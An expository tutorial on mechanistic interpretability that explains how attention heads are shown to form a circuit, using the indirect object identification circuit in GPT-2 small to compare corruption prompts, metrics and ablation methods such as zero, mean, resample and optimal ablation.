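# Circuit discovery by ablation and composition analysis: showing that a set of attention heads is responsible for a behaviour

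## Attention heads, circuits and what it means for heads to be responsible

Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its output from its internal parts. A researcher picks one narrow behaviour of a language model, looks for the few parts of the network that produce it, and then tests by experiment whether those parts are responsible. Often the parts are attention heads, small units that carry information from one position in a text to another. The set of parts found this way is called a circuit. In a much-studied example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, identified 26 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, as the circuit that picks the right name at the end of a certain kind of sentence.

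### The residual stream

A model of this kind takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials gives the probability that each token comes next. The difference between two tokens' logits therefore determines the ratio of their probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

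On the way from tokens to logits the model holds a vector at every token position, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. The vector starts out as an embedding, which encodes the token and its place in the text. Twelve layers follow. Each has an attention layer, which consists of 12 heads, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on every position separately. Both compute something from the vectors they receive and add the result back in, so the vector after layer L is a running sum, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, spell out:

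```
stream after layer L = embedding + sum of all attention and MLP outputs up to layer L
```

This sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. The output of a head in layer 2 is still there in layer 9 unless something in between adds its negative. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the sum at the last position into logits. A matrix acts on each term of a sum separately, so each head's output contributes its own share to the logit of, say, "Mary". The shares are exact only up to a common factor, because a normalisation step rescales the stream before each block reads it, by an amount that depends on the whole sum.

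The 12 heads in a layer run in parallel, and none receives the output of the others in that layer. Textbooks tend to obscure this by stacking the heads' results into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into blocks, one per head, which turns the product into a sum of 12 terms. A researcher can therefore delete or replace one head's term without changing the other 11. However, only the heads' outputs add up this way. Later heads and MLPs respond non-linearly to the residual stream, so removing two heads together can do more or less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

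### What one head computes

Write x for the residual stream that a head reads, with one column x_i for each token position i. The head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and output, and they matter only in two products:

```
W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K          W_OV = W_O W_V

A = softmax(xᵀ W_QK x / √d_head)

output at position i = Σ_j A_ij · W_OV x_j
```

For each pair of positions i and j, the first product gives a score for how well the query at i matches the key at j. The softmax turns the scores for each i into positive weights that sum to 1, called the attention pattern A. In GPT models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. (The constant d_head, 64 in GPT-2 small, keeps the scores in a moderate range. Elhage and colleagues leave it out.) The head then adds to position i the sum of the vectors W_OV x_j, weighted by A, or in shorthand, A times W_OV x.

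The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it writes from there. Suppose a head at the last word of a sentence puts a weight of 0.6 on "Mary". It adds 0.6 times W_OV x_Mary to the residual stream, plus small contributions from the other words. If the OV matrix maps the vector at "Mary" to a direction that raises the logit of "Mary", the head copies the name. If the sign of the OV matrix were reversed, the same attention pattern would make "Mary" less likely. GPT-2 small has heads of both kinds, which is one reason why we can't tell what a head does only from where it attends.

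Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how far where a head attends can be separated from what information it moves. They imagine running the model once to record all its attention patterns, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In a model without MLPs, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because all the non-linearity was in the choice of where to attend.

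Both products are 768 by 768 matrices, but their rank is at most 64. Each head therefore reads from and writes to a small part of the residual stream, and one head can easily read nothing that another writes. The details differ in newer models. In Llama 3, for example, groups of heads share key and value weights, which is called grouped-query attention.

### Nodes, edges, paths and circuits

Since every later layer reads the same running sum, a head's output can reach any head in a later layer through that head's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes the information it moves.

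This lets us treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the heads, the MLPs, the embedding and the logits. An edge runs from each node to every input of a later node that its output can enter. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, which gives 28,512 edges between heads when queries, keys and values are counted separately. A path is a chain of edges. A head can affect the logits directly or through other heads that read its output. Much of the method consists of distinguishing these direct and indirect effects, either by intervening on chosen paths (path patching) or by computing composition scores from the weights.

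A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that someone claims to be responsible for a behaviour. This definition leaves open, among other things, what counts as a node. Barez and colleagues allow nodes to be whole components, such as heads, or "features", which are directions or other structures inside the activations that match some concept. If the nodes are heads, there is still a choice about whether to count a head separately at each token position. Wang and colleagues do, and by that count their circuit is 1.1% of the model. It also contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, which is 18%. Both figures are correct, but the first alone may make the circuit seem smaller than it is.

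A subgraph also cannot run by itself, because its nodes need a full residual stream. The experimenter has to replace the missing parts with zeros, averages, or values from another prompt. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that a circuit's evaluation depends on this choice, which can even reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Some parts of the model may also stay running without being listed in the circuit. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running when they tested their heads, so "26 heads do the task" means 26 heads together with all the MLPs. When they replaced the output of every MLP after the first with average values, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one.

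These ideas developed over about three years. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used a method from causal statistics to split an effect into a direct part and a part that runs through an intermediary. In their medical example, a drug causes headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them also affects their health. In the language model, an attention head takes the place of the aspirin. Vig and colleagues changed a pronoun in the prompt from "she" to "he", gave chosen heads the attention weights they would have under the changed prompt, kept everything else the same, and measured the shift in the model's gender bias. Intervening on ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues developed the algebra of heads and paths, working with models of at most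 two layers and no MLPs. Wang and colleagues then applied both approaches to a complete language model and tried to explain one behaviour from input to output.

### The running example

The behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues label the indirect object ("Mary") IO, the first and second mentions of the subject ("John") S1 and S2, and the last token ("to") END. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. The logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the indirect object.

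They chose the task partly because a simple procedure solves it:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard the name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains.

A single head seems unable to do all of this. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), a toy model with one layer and one head learned to output one of the two names in the prompt but gave each a probability of about one half, so it could copy a name but not select the right one. The published circuit for GPT-2 small has seven classes of heads with different roles. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

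| Class | Heads | Acts at | Job in the published account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | token after S1 | Copy information about the subject onto the token that follows it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | Attend to S1 and signal that the name is a repeat and where it first stood |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Attend to the token after S1 and supply the same signal by another route |
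| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Attend to S2 and steer the name movers away from the subject |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | Attend to the indirect object and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Take over when the name movers are missing |

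In the example sentence, the heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before, and where. The S-inhibition heads carry this information to the final "to" by V-composition, where it changes the queries of the name movers (Q-composition). The name movers then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy what they attend to. The circuit matches the three-step procedure only roughly, since nothing deletes "John" from the residual stream, and ten of the 26 heads (the negative and backup name movers) don't correspond to any step.

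Researchers still use these role assignments as a reference. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), for example, tests a new law about ablation on them because other researchers had already established the roles.

### Four claims in one sentence

"These heads are responsible for the behaviour" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others. Wang and colleagues describe a toy model that contains two separate circuits, each of which computes the right answer, and that needs only one of them. Removing either circuit does no harm because the other still works, and a researcher who has found only one has missed half of what the model uses.

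The first claim is that removing the heads harms the behaviour. To test it, researchers ablate the heads in an otherwise intact model and measure the drop in performance. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) calls this necessity, which in its strict form requires the behaviour to disappear. Knocking out the first MLP of GPT-2 small makes the model prefer the wrong name, but that alone is a poor reason to think the MLP works out who received the drink. A head can also be involved even if removing it does little harm. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads compensated. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a test can show the effect of the chosen ablation on the chosen prompts, but not that the behaviour sits in this circuit alone.

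The second claim is that the heads suffice. To test it, researchers keep the proposed heads, knock out all the others, and measure how much of the behaviour is left. The 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports that the smallest sufficient set in GPT-2 small is only three of the four S-inhibition heads. The two results do not conflict, because the later study replaces the outputs of a few heads at the last position with their outputs on another prompt, and leaves the rest of the model working. Three heads are enough to redirect the answer in this way, but they could hardly produce it with the other 141 knocked out.

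The same study shows why the claim has to be about a set of heads. No single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, yet three heads together passed the threshold of 0.9. Adding the separate effects of three heads would have predicted at most about 0.22. Vig and colleagues found nearly the opposite for gender bias, where the separate effects of all heads summed to within about 11% of their joint effect. Whether the effects of heads add up or depend on one another seems to vary with the behaviour, so researchers have to measure it each time.

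The third claim is that the circuit leaves out nothing the model uses. The toy model shows that the first two kinds of test can miss such a gap. To test for one, researchers remove the same heads from the proposed circuit and from the full model. If the circuit's performance collapses but the full model's does not, the model has parts outside the circuit that do the same job. Wang and colleagues call this criterion completeness, alongside faithfulness (the circuit performs like the model) and minimality (it has no needless parts). Papers don't use these terms consistently. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses "completeness" for how far performance collapses when the circuit is ablated, which is evidence for the first claim, so it helps to check which experiment the term refers to.

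The final claim is that each head does the job its label assigns to it. A set of heads could pass every test so far with all its labels wrong, because those tests only measure effects on the output. Testing the labels requires examining the heads themselves: where they attend, what their OV matrices write, how they behave on text built to test the supposed role, and whether their output enters the next head by the stated route. Some published labels are better supported than others. Induction heads, as Elhage and colleagues first described them, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. In the IOI circuit they instead supply the location of a repeated name, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how. They also did not check the duplicate-token heads' weight matrices, for lack of time.

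A patch can change a model's answer without acting on the mechanism the model normally uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recounts a case from Makelov and colleagues in which a patch changed the answer by activating a pathway that had been dormant.

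## Choosing the prompts, the comparison prompts and the measure

Before intervening on any head, a researcher has to choose prompts that show the behaviour, other prompts to compare them with, and a number to measure. Together these choices define what the circuit has to explain. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, write the behaviour as a difference:

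```
behaviour = M(clean prompt) − M(corrupted prompt)
```

The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is a matched prompt without the information the behaviour needs. M is the measure, for example the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". A good circuit reproduces the difference in M between the two prompts. Changing the corrupted prompt or the measure changes the difference the circuit must explain, even with the same model.

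Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run with its output from a run on another prompt, and the choice of that other prompt affects which components the experiment finds. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". If the other prompt is "The Louvre is in", the experiment locates the components that deal with the landmark. If it is an Italian translation of the original prompt, the experiment locates the components that represent the language. The experiment misses components that work the same way on both prompts. For example, patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden would not find a head that signals "the answer is a country", even if the model depends on it.

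According to *Query Circuits* (2025), one multiple-choice benchmark built its corrupted questions by relabelling the options from (A)–(D) to (1)–(4). The circuits found this way consist mainly of connections that match labels, so we learn little from them about how the model links the question to the right option.

The choice of clean prompts also limits the claim. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results don't support conclusions about behaviour on other prompts, and Wu and colleagues found that different templates for the same task can activate different circuits.

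### The IOI prompts and their corruptions

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, each with the two names in either order. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from hand-made lists of common words. Every inserted word is a single token. On these prompts, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 and ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but it gives the right name a mean probability of only 49%. A logit difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1, so the wrong name gets between 1 and 2%, and roughly half of the probability goes to words that are neither name.

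There are many ways to corrupt such a prompt. The table adapts examples from Heimersheim and Nanda and from Wang and colleagues to the sentence in which Mary and John went to the store and John gave a drink to someone.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … Mary | Which name occurs twice, so both the answer and its position | The two names and their order; the fact that one is repeated |
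| John, Mary … Mary | The answer | The answer's position; the repetition |
| John, Mary … John | The answer's position | The answer; which name is repeated |
| Alice, Bob … Bob | The names | All positions; the repetition |
| Alice, Bob … Carol | The names and the repetition; no name is the right answer any more | The template and its grammar |

Wang and colleagues call the prompts in the last row ABC prompts. They knocked out heads by replacing each head's output with its average over these prompts (mean ablation). Every ordinary IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so an average over those prompts would still carry the information that some name occurs twice.

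In the first row, by contrast, only the second "John" changes, which gives a valid IOI prompt with the opposite answer. This reverses the behaviour, so the logit difference, still measured with the original names, should average about −3.56. ABC prompts remove the behaviour, and the difference should average about zero because neither original name appears. A head that only signals "some name is repeated" would give the same output on the swapped prompt, so patching from that prompt would miss it. Patching from ABC prompts could find it, but would not separate it from heads that carry the names themselves.

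Wang and colleagues used the narrower corruptions to find out what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from other prompts and left the rest of the model to respond. With outputs from prompts that had random names in the original positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With outputs from prompts where the first two names had changed places, it fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. Across all six combinations the result was close to

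```
logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name
```

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and the name variable is 0 for a random name. The mean error was 7% of the baseline. These heads thus signal mostly where the repeated name first stood, and to a lesser degree which name it is. ABC prompts alone could not have shown this, because they remove both signals at once.

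Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the prompt for exploring and wide changes for confirming a finished circuit. Wide changes vary everything the hypothesis mentions. The ABC prompts are still used for IOI. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applies them to every variant of the task it studies, including passive sentences and sentences with filler text.

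The effect of the comparison prompts varies between tasks. *CircuitSteer* (2026) studied circuits made of features instead of heads in Gemma-2-2B, keeping the target prompts fixed and changing only the contrasting ones. On one task, after the contrasting prompts were switched to general web text, only 7% of the edges in either circuit appeared in both, but the steering vectors computed from the two circuits remained similar. On a task about sycophancy, discovery failed completely when the contrasting text lacked the multiple-choice format of the target prompts. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four kinds of corruption in protein models and found that the choice affected the size of the circuit more than it affected the mechanism.

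### Replacing tokens or adding noise

A researcher can add random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens instead of writing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared this with token replacement in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. On 500 IOI prompts, they either replaced the second "John" with "Mary" or added Gaussian noise to its embedding, with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. They then restored the clean output of one head at a time and measured how far the right answer recovered. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

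| Corruption | Measure | Detected as helping | Detected as hurting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other name | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Other name | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Other name | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
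| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

All of these heads belong to the published circuit, but no row includes more than eight of the circuit's 26 heads. With logit difference as the measure, the lists for the two corruptions differ by only one head, so I don't think the lists alone are much of an argument against using noise.

Measurements inside the model give better evidence. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average attention of 0.58 on the indirect object. Replacing the name preserved this pattern with the roles exchanged, while noise split the heads' attention, with 0.26 on the indirect object and 0.21 on the first mention of the subject. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovered the whole logit difference after a name replacement (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 of it after noise. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful,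 although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda tentatively conclude that noise puts the model in a state that never occurs on real text, and they recommend token replacement wherever possible.

The direction of the bias varies. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as token replacement did, whereas for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, token replacement produced the sharper peak.

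The choice of token to corrupt can matter more than the corruption method. Every row of the table misses two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 10.0. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names and left the second "John" alone, logit difference detected all three name movers and both negative ones, but none of the S-inhibition heads that steer the name movers. Either experiment alone would miss heads that the other finds.

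### Logit difference, probability, accuracy and KL divergence

The usual measures are the logit difference, the probability of the right answer, accuracy (how often the right answer ranks first) and the KL divergence, which compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run:

```
KL(clean ‖ patched) = Σ_t P_clean(t) · log( P_clean(t) / P_patched(t) )
```

An invented model with a three-token vocabulary shows how they differ. The first three rows start from a corrupted prompt and restore one head that adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", or one that subtracts 2. The last two start from a clean prompt and raise the logit of "the" by 6.

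| Run | Mary | John | the | Logit difference | P(Mary) | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 1 | 4 | 3 | −3 | 0.035 | John |
| Helpful head restored | 3 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 0.212 | John |
| Harmful head restored | −1 | 4 | 3 | −5 | 0.005 | John |
| Clean | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.936 | Mary |
| "the" raised | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 0.118 | the |

The two heads are equally strong, each moving the logit difference by 2. The helpful head raises the probability by 0.177, but the harmful head lowers it by only 0.030 because the probability was already near zero. Neither head changes the accuracy.

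Measuring probability can miss a head that lowers it, as happened with the negative name mover 11.10 in GPT-2 small. After the name replacement, the model gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Restoring 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, less than the detection threshold of 0.027. With ABC prompts the starting probability was 0.0005, and Zhang and Nanda detected neither negative name mover by probability, but they still detected both by logit difference.

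The last row of the table has the opposite problem. The model would now answer "the", but the logit difference is still 3. KL divergence rises from 0 to 1.96, but it would rise after any other change in the output too, even one unrelated to who received the drink. It also doesn't show whether a removed head was helpful or harmful, because removing either kind moves the output away from the clean run.

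Logit difference ignores every answer except the two being compared, and whether that is a fault depends on the question. Zhang and Nanda count it as an advantage. A head that raises the logits of all names equally helps the model produce a name but doesn't help it choose between "Mary" and "John", and the subtraction cancels that head's contribution. They therefore recommend logit difference, advise against probability, and consider KL divergence reasonable.

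Later work mostly adds to this advice. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports the probability difference, P(Mary) − P(John), because raw logits can mislead when other tokens take up much of the probability or when that share varies a lot between prompts. The probability difference does reflect the third answer in the example, but it does not solve the other problem, because restoring the helpful head changes it by 0.31 and restoring the harmful head changes it by only 0.05. Wu and colleagues also use the probability difference, and they report numerical problems with KL divergence. It seems sensible to report both a logit-based and a probability-based measure and to investigate any head on which they disagree.

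Some tasks have more than two candidate answers. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the right option's logit with the mean over all four options, so the measure also captures heads that work by lowering the wrong options' logits. For prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17", where any later year is admissible, *Beyond Patching* adds up the probabilities of the admissible years and subtracts those of the others. Zhang and Nanda summed logits instead, which is riskier when the sets differ in size. In this example, 54 two-digit endings are above 45 (46 to 99) and 45 are below it (00 to 44), so adding 1 to every logit would raise the score by 9 without changing any probabilities.

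### Checks before the first intervention

The model has to be able to do the task on each kind of item, not just on average. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) generated 300 IOI prompts with eight different objects and counted an answer as right only if the model's first generated word was the indirect object. GPT-2 small got 79.7% right. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gave "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. Over five random seeds, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%. They describe their overall accuracy as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but Wang and colleagues' 99.3% measures only how often the model preferred the indirect object to the other name, which it can do even when its top answer is a third word. Discarding failed prompts, as Zhang and Nanda did for arithmetic, is legitimate,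 but the circuit is then established only for prompts the model gets right.

The corruption also has to change the model's output enough to measure. Researchers usually divide a patch's effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, and if that gap is close to zero, the result is mostly noise. *CircuitKIT* (2026), the toolkit by Seth and colleagues, therefore separates corruptions that are meant to change the answer from those that should preserve it, such as paraphrases. The second kind is useful for testing a finished circuit but not for finding one, because it leaves little or no gap to measure.

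Clean and corrupted prompts must align token by token, because patching copies the output at one position in one run into the same position in the other. If a replacement name takes two tokens where the original took one, every later token shifts by one position. Tokenizers differ, so names that are single tokens for GPT-2 may take several tokens in another model. For this reason, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) generates its prompts separately for each tokenizer, and *CircuitKIT* filters out pairs that don't align.

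Finally, researchers should keep some prompts unseen until the circuit is finished. *Circuit Condensation* uses separate prompts for training, validation and a sealed final test, with no clean prompt in more than one set. All three sets draw on the same templates and word lists, though, so success on the final test shows only that the circuit works on new sentences of a familiar form. Researchers have to hold back whole templates to test whether it also works with different wording.

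## Removing or replacing the output of a single head

To test one head, a researcher overwrites its output while the model runs and measures how the answer changes. Experiments differ in the replacement value and the prompt, and either choice can change the conclusion about the head.

### The procedure

*PatchLens* (2026) describes a patching experiment as two prompts and three forward passes. For head 9.9 in the running example, the steps are:

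1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the output of head 9.9 at every token position.
2. Run the model on the destination prompt without interfering, and record the measure, for example the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
3. Run the destination prompt again. When the run reaches layer 9, replace the output of head 9.9 with the saved one, at one position or at all of them.
4. Continue the run. Everything after the head recomputes from the changed residual stream, including the attention patterns of later heads.
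5. Record the measure again and compare it with the value from step 2.

Because of step 4, the result includes the head's effect on the logits through every route, direct or through other heads. The researcher repeats steps 3 to 5 for each head and averages over many pairs of prompts. In GPT-2 small, this takes 144 patched runs per pair. Patching each head separately at each of the 14 tokens in the example sentence takes 2,016 runs, so researchers often use gradient approximations in larger models. Zero and mean ablation insert a fixed value, so they don't need a source prompt for each run.

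### What to put in the head's place

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a head's output can hurt performance. The first is deletion, where later layers lose information about the prompt, and only this effect shows what the head contributed. The second, which the paper calls spoofing, is that the new value adds false information, either because it matches a different prompt or because it contradicts the rest of the residual stream in a way that never occurred in training.

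**Zero ablation** sets the head's output to zero, which deletes everything the head writes, including any part that is the same for every prompt. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results. They suggest this is because later components may rely on a head's average output as if it were a constant term in their own computation. Zero would be a neutral value if training had regularly switched off whole components at random, but Li and Janson expect such training to spread the work over more components, which makes a model harder to analyse. When they zero a head, they leave the padding token at the start of the text unchanged. Heads often attend to this token when nothing else is relevant, and its content is the same for every prompt.

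**Mean ablation** replaces the output with its average over a reference set. This deletes what varies within the set and preserves what is constant, so the set has to contain the right prompts. Besides using ABC prompts, Wang and colleagues averaged separately within each template. The tenth token may be a name in one template and a verb in another, so averaging over all templates would mix grammatical roles and delete information about sentence structure along with the names. If prompts differ in length, the average at the last position of the longest prompt comes from that prompt alone and identifies it exactly. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

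An invented head shows how far these two methods can disagree. It writes two numbers. The first, c, is 4 on every prompt. The second, s, is 1 if the indirect object comes before the subject and −1 if it comes after. A later head copies a name only if c is at least 2, so that

```
logit difference = 3 · [c ≥ 2] + 0.5 · s · y
```

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and y is the value of s that fits the prompt.

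| Replacement | c | s | Average logit difference | Drop | Distance from the head's nearest normal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | y | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Mean | 4 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output on a random prompt | 4 | 1 or −1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output on a prompt with the opposite order | 4 | −y | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Own output plus noise (standard deviation 3) | 4 + noise | y + noise | 2.74 | 0.76 | varies |

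Zero ablation makes the head look responsible for the whole logit difference, while mean ablation attributes a seventh of it to the head. The ranking of heads can change too. A second head with no constant and a signal worth 2 logits would rank below this one under zero ablation and above it under mean ablation. If the question is how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John", mean ablation gives the better answer, because c is the same whoever received the drink. However, mean ablation cannot show that the later head needs c.

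**Resample ablation** replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt. This removes what is specific to the original prompt and preserves whatever the two prompts share. The inserted vector is one the head really produces, which the mean may not be. The risk is spoofing, where the inserted value misleads the rest of the model. Li and Janson imagine a classifier with two possible inputs that relies on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, the best it can do is give each label a probability of one half, and the KL divergence is log 2, about 0.69. If it receives the component's value for the other input, it becomes certain of the wrong label and the divergence is infinite.

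Many researchers resample from a matched prompt instead of a random one, for example the same sentence with ABC names. This keeps the template, place and object the same, so fewer contradictions arise. But the inserted value still depends on the original prompt, so Li and Janson class this as a partial ablation.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching from a matched prompt over zero and mean ablation, partly because it tends to keep the model closer to its usual activations. Li and Janson doubt that closeness is the right standard. The activations in a layer nearly determine one another, so changing almost any one of them alone gives a combination the model has never produced. They judge a replacement value by whether later layers respond to it as if it carried information.

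**Gaussian noise** is also a partial ablation, because it adds to the original output without removing it. In the invented example, the noise leaves the signal's average contribution at 0.5, and the whole drop of 0.76 comes from the roughly one quarter of runs in which c falls below 2. With a standard deviation of 1 the drop would be only 0.07, so the result depends on an arbitrary noise level. In practice, researchers more often add the noise to the token embeddings and then restore clean activations. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than the original experiments used, the model can still recover the right answer. Li and Janson repeated such an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, comparing noise added to the subject's embeddings with a fitted constant that replaced them. With noise, restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of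 the lost probability, and even windows around layers 15 to 23, which seem to matter little, recovered 7.0% on average. With the constant, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%, so the difference between layers was much clearer.

**Optimal ablation** is Li and Janson's name for replacing a head's output with such a fitted constant:

```
a* = the constant a that minimises the average over prompts of
     KL( normal output ‖ output with the head set to a )
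```

By this measure, the best constant does no more damage than any other replacement that is independent of the prompt. A random replacement draws its constant at random, so its average loss cannot be lower than the loss of the best one. Zero, mean and random-prompt replacements delete just as much information, so Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from them to spoofing. The best constant has no closed-form formula, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They fit the 64 numbers that enter a head's output matrix, not the 768 that leave it, so that the constant can write only to the subspace the head can write to.

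The mean is already the best constant when later layers respond linearly and the loss is squared error, but it can be a poor choice in other cases. Suppose that c in the example were 4 on half of the prompts and −4 on the other half, and that the later head only required the absolute value of c to be at least 2. The mean of c would be 0, a value the head never writes, and mean ablation would cause a drop of 3.5. Setting c to 4 and s to 0 would cause a drop of only 0.5.

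Li and Janson compared the methods on IOI for all 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small. They measured damage by KL divergence and checked how closely each method's ranking of components agreed with the ranking from matched ABC prompts.

| Replacement | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with matched ABC prompts |
|---|---|---|
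| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random IOI prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over ABC prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Matched ABC prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Fitted constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the replacement value caused about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. The median component probably matters little for IOI, so I would not apply these fractions to the name movers. Mean and random-prompt ablation match the reference ranking about equally well, and zero ablation does clearly worse.

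Optimal ablation also has drawbacks. It needs a separate optimisation for each set of prompts, and KL divergence does not show whether a head helped or hurt. Li and Janson concede that the fitted constant may also activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They think a model is unlikely to contain many of these, because redundancy wastes capacity, but the backup name movers show that GPT-2 small has at least some. For a first pass over the heads, using a head's output on a matched prompt or its mean output over ABC prompts is simpler and nearly as informative. The choice of replacement matters more when a researcher ablates everything outside a proposed circuit at once.

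### Noising and denoising

With a clean and a corrupted prompt, there are two directions to patch in. Noising puts a corrupted output into the clean run, to see what breaks the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean output into the corrupted run, to see what restores it. On a common scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full effect),

```
noising effect   = (M(clean) − M(patched)) / (M(clean) − M(corrupted))
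denoising effect = (M(patched) − M(corrupted)) / (M(clean) − M(corrupted))
```

The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same head. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with a case where a third component combines the outputs of two others. Suppose heads A and B each signal that John is the repeated name. The model needs only one of these signals to answer correctly if the third component combines them with OR, but needs both if it combines them with AND.

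| Output of A | Output of B | Experiment | Result under OR | Result under AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | Clean | Noise A | 1 | 0 |
| Clean | Corrupted | Denoise A | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |

If either head A or head B is enough to produce the behaviour (OR), noising A has no effect because B still supplies the signal, while denoising A has the full effect. If both heads are needed (AND), noising A has the full effect, while denoising it has none because B is still corrupted. A researcher who only noises single heads will therefore miss redundant heads, and one who only denoises them will miss heads that work only in combination with others.

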